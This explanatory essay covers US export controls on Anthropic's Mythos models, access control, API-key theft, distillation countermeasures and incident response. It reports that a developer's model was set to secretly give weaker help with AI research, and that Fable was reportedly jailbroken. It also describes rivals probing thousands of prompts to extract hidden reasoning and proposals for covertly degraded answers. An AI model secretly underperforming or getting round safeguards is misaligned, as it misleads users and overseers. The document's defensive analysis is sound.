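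On 26 June the US Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

**The stated reasons.** The government did not publish the order, but Reuters obtained the letter. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, reports that the main concern stated in it was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. In the letter, the government relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security, and the other requires a licence when goods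 might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

Mayer Brown cites press reports that an American company had told officials the safeguards could be bypassed, giving access to the models' full hacking skills. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models shared them. It also said it had tested Fable 5 with the government before launching it on 9 June.

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use models that some of them had presumably helped to build. Allied defenders lost access too. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been able to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. The European Union had negotiated for access to Mythos for weeks, received an offer in early June and lost the offer days later.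 Chatham House points out that such rules also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which help governments assess what the models can do.

The case for the order starts with a real danger. State hackers had already used Claude for spying, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the government's fear some factual basis. Nationality is also quick to check, and a foreign government can pressure citizens abroad whose families still live at home. The two recent insider thieves were both foreign nationals working in the United States. Linwei Ding, who took Google's chip secrets, is Chinese, and Peter Williams, who sold exploits to a Russian broker, is Australian.

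Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may be able to do little except send private letters like this one. If the aim was to take a faulty product off the market quickly, export law achieved that, though it was an odd law to use.

A ban on Chinese and Russian citizens would have missed Williams, who came from one of America's closest allies and sold to Russia. Banning all foreigners would have excluded him, but also a huge number of harmless people. It would still have missed Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of Moscow's most damaging spies, who were both Americans.

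A worked example suggests that barring foreign nationals reduces risk less than cutting the number of people with access, even if foreign nationals are more likely to leak or lose the model. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 people with access are foreign nationals, each with a 0.5% chance a year of leaking or losing it, five times the chance for a citizen. Removing all 600 lowers the chance of at least one loss in a year from about 99% to 75%. Keeping only the 200 people who need the model most, with the same mix of nationalities, lowers it to about 36%.

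Nationality is an even weaker test for intruders whose nationality is never verified. Someone using an API key stolen from an American company appears to be American, and transfer stations open accounts in bulk under false identities. A jailbreak of a public model works equally well for American and foreign extortionists. The order stopped such people only because Anthropic had to shut everyone out.

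The order was also legally doubtful. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown describes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An American customer of Fable with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic had received one.

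The government soon moved to a better test. Its letter of 26 June let foreigners use Mythos 5 if they worked for an organisation it trusted, while Fable 5 stayed off the market although it was more heavily guarded. This makes sense because officials could inspect a list of Mythos users, whereas anyone could open a Fable account, and the reported jailbreak had made officials doubt Fable's filters.

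### What strictness costs

Strict admission rules leave some software flaws unfixed. Project Glasswing's first partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in their first eight weeks, or roughly 1,250 a week. At that rate, they might have found about 2,500 fewer because of the two-week shutdown in June, if they had no other Mythos model to use. The effect on security was probably smaller, since finding a flaw doesn't fix it and many partners already had a long list of repairs. But an organisation that had never been admitted missed much more than two weeks of access.

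The excluded defenders often have the least help. A large American bank can hire experts to do some of what Mythos does, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a popular program usually can't. Attackers choose their own targets and don't have to wait for anyone's approval, so a rule that nominally delays both sides equally can still favour attackers.

Users can also switch to other models. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so a letter from the US government cannot make them unavailable. Gordon reports that Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the order. That same day, Zhipu released a new open model and advertised its independence from other people's rules. Gordon quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expected governments and companies to explore models from outside the United States. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI.

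The order is only partly to blame for this. The four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular marketplace, were already Chinese in the week before Gordon wrote, and price alone could explain that. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (fragments of text) of output from its best model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. A customer who pays fourteen times as much, partly for reliability, has a good reason to reconsider when the product becomes unavailable overnight, but many customers had made their choice long before that.

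When an honest company switches to an open model, the American developer loses a customer but nobody becomes less safe. However, the developer can no longer monitor a spy who switches. Anthropic could describe GTG-20006's targets and tools only because the group used Claude. The value of such information is a reason to keep watching ordinary accounts closely, but it doesn't justify giving possible spies a restricted model, because they could use it to make an exploit that does damage before anyone reads the logs.

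The benefit of a restriction also shrinks as other models catch up. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, according to Gordon. If that estimate also holds for hacking skills, withholding a model keeps its abilities from determined outsiders for perhaps half a year. After that, the restriction mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Chatham House argues that tight controls cannot fully stop valuable technology from spreading. But defenders can fix a lot of software in half a year, which was the point of giving them Mythos Preview first.

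A developer should therefore attach an end date to each restriction and, before that date, check what an outsider can do with the best open model. The IAEA's interval of 12 to 18 months suits reactors, which change slowly, but a list of excluded users written in April 2026 could be out of date by October.

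## Setting the controls and responding when someone gets in

Outsiders can reach a restricted model through customer accounts, API keys, partners and contractors, the developer's own staff, or the computers that store the weights. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in protection against another, so each route needs its own controls.

| Route | Who uses it | Control that raises their cost | Who can still get through |
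|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Bargain hunters, rival AI companies, spies | Identity checks after warning signs, and tracing groups of accounts to one organisation | Criminals with hijacked identities, contractors with a genuine company |
| API keys | Extortionists, activists, resellers | Credentials that expire quickly and open only what the job needs | Anyone who controls the computer that requests the credentials |
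| Partners and contractors | Hobbyists, criminals who want unreleased models, probably state services | Narrow access for each person, and security standards for the partner | A partner's employee who misuses access he needs for his job |
| Staff | Rival companies, state services | Approval by a second person, and logs the employee can't edit | Two employees working together, or one who memorises a secret |
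| Stored weights | State services, perhaps extortionists | Few copies, and limits on outgoing data | A state's top-priority operation |

Most of these controls apply principles that are much older than AI.

### Narrow access that expires quickly

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a list of principles for designing secure computer systems. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user gets only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks.

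A contractor who grades a model's answers needs access to only one model, with its filters on, during working hours. If his login also gives access to unreleased models, anyone who steals or borrows it gets those too. The same risk applies to programs. The AI vendor that GTG-50020 broke into had given its automated testing system the same keys to several AI providers that its live products used. A separate test key with access to one model and a low spending limit would have been much less useful to a thief.

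An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. According to Anthropic, the stolen access that resellers use comes mostly from keys that legitimate customers accidentally leave in their apps, websites or public code. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other secrets.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a replacement for API keys that the company opened to all its business customers in June. A customer's program proves its identity with the login it already has at a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. Anthropic's platform then issues a temporary credential that covers only what the customer has allowed that program to do. Each program can have its own identity, so anyone reading the logs can tell which one sent a request, which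 isn't possible when a dozen programs share one key.

Credentials that expire quickly can save their owners a lot of money. The thief who took METR's key in March used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. At that rate, a credential that lasted an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,200. Even in the worst cases Google described, with charges above $100,000 a day, an hour's use would cost the owner a little over $4,000.

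But expiry doesn't help if the intruder controls the computer that requests the credentials. Anthropic describes one criminal who posed as a discount AI reseller and got victims to install software that stole their logins. The software kept collecting new logins after the old ones were reset, so a victim had to remove it before a reset would help.

The old kind of key still works, and Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends it for work such as prototyping and running scripts. Programmers often take shortcuts in that kind of work, so they will probably keep leaking keys for some time.

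### Controls that don't depend on secrecy

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't easily replace the whole system.

A developer should not rely on secrecy about a restricted model's name and its address on the developer's servers to keep intruders out. Staff, contractors and partners all learn them, and an outsider may guess them, as the forum members who used Mythos Preview apparently did. The developer should assume that everyone knows the address, and check whether each account that sends a request has permission to use that model.

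Secrecy can still slow an attacker down, so Anthropic slightly overstates the case when it argues that AI has ended "security through obscurity" for anything connected to the internet. Its reasoning is that attackers can now search huge numbers of systems and quickly make sense of unusual ones. Nuclear regulators keep the details of their design basis threats secret, and RAND recommends that developers aiming for SL4 keep the details of their weight protection confidential. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secrecy as an extra obstacle, as long as the system stays secure when the secret gets out.

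Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to check every request instead of relying on an earlier check. Suppose a security researcher logs in on Monday and loses his Red Team Access on Tuesday. A system that checks permissions only at login might let him keep developing exploits until he logs out.

Developers check what people ask for as well as who is asking, and there is some evidence that checking requests works. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about making bird flu more dangerous to mammals. All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, and the company attributes this to the biology filters on its stronger ones. It estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help. Outsiders can't check that estimate, but a filter that pushes someone onto a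 weaker model reduces the help they get, even if it doesn't stop them.

Other kinds of misuse look harmless one request at a time. In April a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in any single conversation showed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to a human.

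Anthropic concluded from several biology cases that filters can't be the only safeguard when the same question could come from a drug researcher or a weapons programme. It also wants evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and records it can examine later.

### Staff and stored weights

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Other protections depend on this, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected one. If an engineer leaves a spare copy on a test server, a thief can take it without getting past the protections on the main store.

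RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software can narrow the disagreement, since most people who work with a model need to run it but not copy the weights. If they can reach the weights only through a program that runs the model, more people can work on it without being able to steal the weights.

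For the remaining cases, a developer can require a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this too, comparing it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists two-person approval for access to weights among more than 100 security controls that the company introduced in 2025. A foreign service then has to recruit two employees with the right access, and anyone it approaches could report it. But the rule wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied documents about Google's chips and software and didn't need the weights.

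Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

If outbound data is limited to one megabyte per second, about 86 gigabytes can leave in a day, enough for roughly 14 billion words of text. A service that only sends answers to customers could fit within that limit. But an engineer moving a two-terabyte model to a new data centre would have to wait 23 days, just as a thief would, unless he got an exception. The limit therefore mostly inconveniences the developer's own staff, and every exception they get gives a thief an opportunity. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because an intruder who has taken over a server may be able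 to change its software.

RAND's experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. They saw it as the next big step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use with large models.

### Making distillation harder

A rival needs many accounts to distil a model, so making each account more expensive can slow it down. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

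Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the user must present a physical government ID, not a photocopy or screenshot, and may have to take a live selfie. A company must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

Alibaba opened its first group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. If each account had needed a different person with a real passport, the campaign would have cost far more. A passport requirement wouldn't stop a group like GTG-50020, which hijacks real people's identity checks, but hijacking a check takes more effort than creating an email address. Customers can also see the check, so an honest customer who fails it can try again or appeal.

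Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before it acts, because banning one account would warn the operator and leave the others running. But investigation takes time. Alibaba collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so a week's delay at that rate could give it about 20 million more. Anthropic's research found that a rival can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so even a thorough investigation does little good if it finishes after the rival has enough data.

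Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. A model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard question, and rivals value this text because it teaches their models how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the conversation before Claude's reasoning. The reasoning is encrypted, but copiers often edit the earlier text to make Claude reveal the reasoning.

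Rivals have tried hard to get the full reasoning anyway. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, and although Claude refused most of them, the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Summaries are also less useful to honest customers, such as a programmer who wants to know why an AI agent made a mistake.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies

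1. detect and block suspicious requests, accounts and behaviour, for example by comparing what a subscriber pays with how much he uses, and by watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use;
2. subtly alter the answers to suspected distillation requests, so that the copier gains less from them;
3. share information with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, since a copier may spread its requests across all of them.

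Developers were already doing much of the first. The third would help in cases like Zhipu's, whose employees gave up on Fable and moved to another company's model, because that company could have been warned about them. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies don't explain who would organise the sharing, or what legal protection competitors would have for exchanging information about customers.

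### The problem with secretly altered answers

The second recommendation is the most controversial. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want this done only for requests judged malicious with high confidence. According to SecureWorld, the changes to answers could include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The developer wouldn't tell the suspect about the changes, but would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, whose test results would otherwise be wrong.

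The argument for secretly making a copier's answers worse is that a banned copier would know to switch accounts. A copier who doesn't notice the change may spend weeks training on the worse answers.

A wrongly suspected customer also gets the worse answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry group, notes that countermeasures are particularly hard to balance because distillation also has legitimate uses. A company that tests a model on a million questions can look a lot like one that is copying it.

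When copiers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than guilty ones. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to copiers, and a detector that catches 90% of copiers but also flags 1% of honest customers. It will flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers, so more than two thirds of the accounts that get altered answers will belong to honest customers. If the detector flags only 0.1% of honest customers, it will flag 995 of them, or about 18% of all flagged accounts.

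The result looks better when counting altered answers instead of accounts, because copiers send so many requests. If each copier's account sends 850 requests a day and each honest account sends 50, honest customers receive only about 12% of the altered answers, even at the 1% error rate. But that low share does little to help a hospital whose programmers get shallow advice and don't know it.

Anthropic had already tried a similar measure on people using Claude for AI research. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the model's 319-page safety document that Fable would secretly give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast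 AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so that Fable passes such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding it. According to Anthropic, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. The company thought it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and make very few mistakes. Secrecy may reduce the number of innocent people affected, but the people who are affected can't complain or switch to another model, and the developer doesn't find out about its mistakes.

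Howard's objection also applies to distillation. The developer decides who counts as a copier, and it competes with many of the companies it might suspect. If its decisions are secret, nobody outside can tell whether it has good reasons for weakening the answers it gives a rival.

The secrecy may not last, either. The agencies report in the same advisory that Chinese companies already check for countermeasures by testing the quality of the answers they collect. Publishing the recommendation gave these companies another reason to check, and it gave honest heavy users a reason to wonder about their own results.

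Secretly altering a model's outputs is easiest to justify for accounts that the developer has already traced to a copying campaign and could ban outright. The developer should still set a date for someone to review each case, because customers who don't know they are suspects can't appeal.

### How failure shows itself

When someone uses a stolen API key, the requests appear to come from a customer the developer trusts. GTG-50029, the activist who attacked European political parties, mixed his requests with the real owners' traffic for a month. METR found that monitoring the volume of use doesn't help much when the owner is a heavy user. A change in the kind of work can reveal more. If a shop normally uses its key to answer questions about deliveries, and one night the key is used to examine other companies' networks, the developer should call the shop.

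RAND also recommends decoys. A developer or partner can leave a key where an intruder might look, but never use it for real work. Any request made with that key then reveals an intruder, even one who imitates a customer well.

A banned organisation may return through other accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second. The platform that served life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't operate also came back within days of its ban in May, and within weeks its operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of success. It is better to measure how long the organisation stays away, and to look for similar requests from other accounts in the days after a ban.

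Partners are harder to watch, because the developer often can't see what happens on their systems. After the ban, the life science platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners whose arrangements with Anthropic meant that the content of requests wasn't kept. In April, Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labelling vendors were misusing a key. METR also heard about the motives of its attackers in May from somebody else. A developer should make it easy for outsiders to report a problem and have someone read the reports every day, including at weekends.

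RAND expects suppliers to match the developer's own security from SL3 upwards. Some labelling companies and small evaluators couldn't meet that standard. The developer can pay for their improvements, let them work only on its own systems, or give them a less sensitive model.

### What to do after an intrusion

The response should follow roughly the same order whether the intruder has an account or the weights, but it can achieve much less if they have the weights.

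| Step | Someone is using an account or key | Someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Close the account and cancel every credential it created | Stop any further copying, although the thief keeps what he has |
| Preserve records | Save the requests and the answers | Save the logs of who reached the storage, since the developer will have no record of later use |
| Work out what was possible | Everything the account could do while it was open | Everything the model can do, without filters and with no end date |
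| Warn those affected | The key's owner, and makers of software the intruder may have attacked | The government, other developers, and the likely targets of the model's abilities |
| Close the route | Fix the leak and look for others like it | Do the same, to protect the next model |

The first step is to cut off access, because intruders move quickly. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to close an account, because waiting for a meeting may take too long.

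In a 2012 guide to handling security incidents, the American standards agency NIST warned that it is dangerous to leave an intruder alone for a while to learn more about him, because he may gain more access or attack somebody else in the meantime. Anthropic's practice of tracing a distillation network before banning it is a reasonable exception when the accounts can only reach a filtered public model, because a few more days of copying does limited harm. An intruder with access to a model that writes exploits could do a great deal of harm in the same few days.

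Within the same hour, the developer should stop any automatic deletion of records. Under Anthropic's 30-day default for Mythos data, if an intruder had access for six weeks before anyone noticed, the first 12 days of records would already be gone, and another day's records would be deleted every day. If the developer doesn't store an account's requests, the account's owner may have the only copy, so the developer has to ask for it quickly.

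Next, investigators should list everything the intruder could have done with the models and files the credential gave access to, for the whole time it worked, and cross out only what complete records rule out. The intruder's own account can suggest where to look, but it isn't a reason to cross anything out. If a key gave access to an unfiltered model for two weeks and the records cover only one, the developer should plan for the possibility that the intruder wrote working exploits during the other week.

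The investigators should also be people who couldn't have caused the leak. L3Harris put Peter Williams in charge of investigating the leak of its exploits, and he was the one selling them.

The list shows whom to warn. The owner of a stolen key is among the first, since he may be paying the bill and has probably had other passwords stolen. If the thief took several providers' keys from the same machine, the other providers need to know too. Some victims may be the intruder's own customers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their users' conversations to Claude, including working passwords for a Russian government database and personal details of hundreds of people. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

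A developer has good reason to warn others before everything is certain. A software maker can use even a vague warning to look for strange activity, and the developer can correct the warning later.

Closing the route takes longest because the intruder may have created other ways in. ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside their victims' systems so they could return after the victims changed the old ones. GTG-50029 tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the activist back in. A developer therefore has to replace every credential the intruder could have accessed and check its backups before using them. It should also look for the same weakness at its other partners. GTG-50020 used one successful attack as the template for attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, so an early warning from its first victim could have helped the others.

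If someone has stolen the weights, these steps mostly protect the next model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time permanently leaked: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose leak became public in January 2024. Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and somebody posted it online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

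Once a thief has the weights, running the model is comparatively cheap. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Its study doesn't cover how to limit the harm after a theft, and developers have published much less about that than about preventing theft.

Part of the response to a theft is to give defenders the same abilities as fast as possible. If a thief has a model that can find and exploit flaws in common software, the people who maintain that software need it at least as much as he does. The developer should therefore decide in advance which organisations it would admit in an emergency and have their accounts ready, so that identity checks don't delay them while the thief is already using the model.
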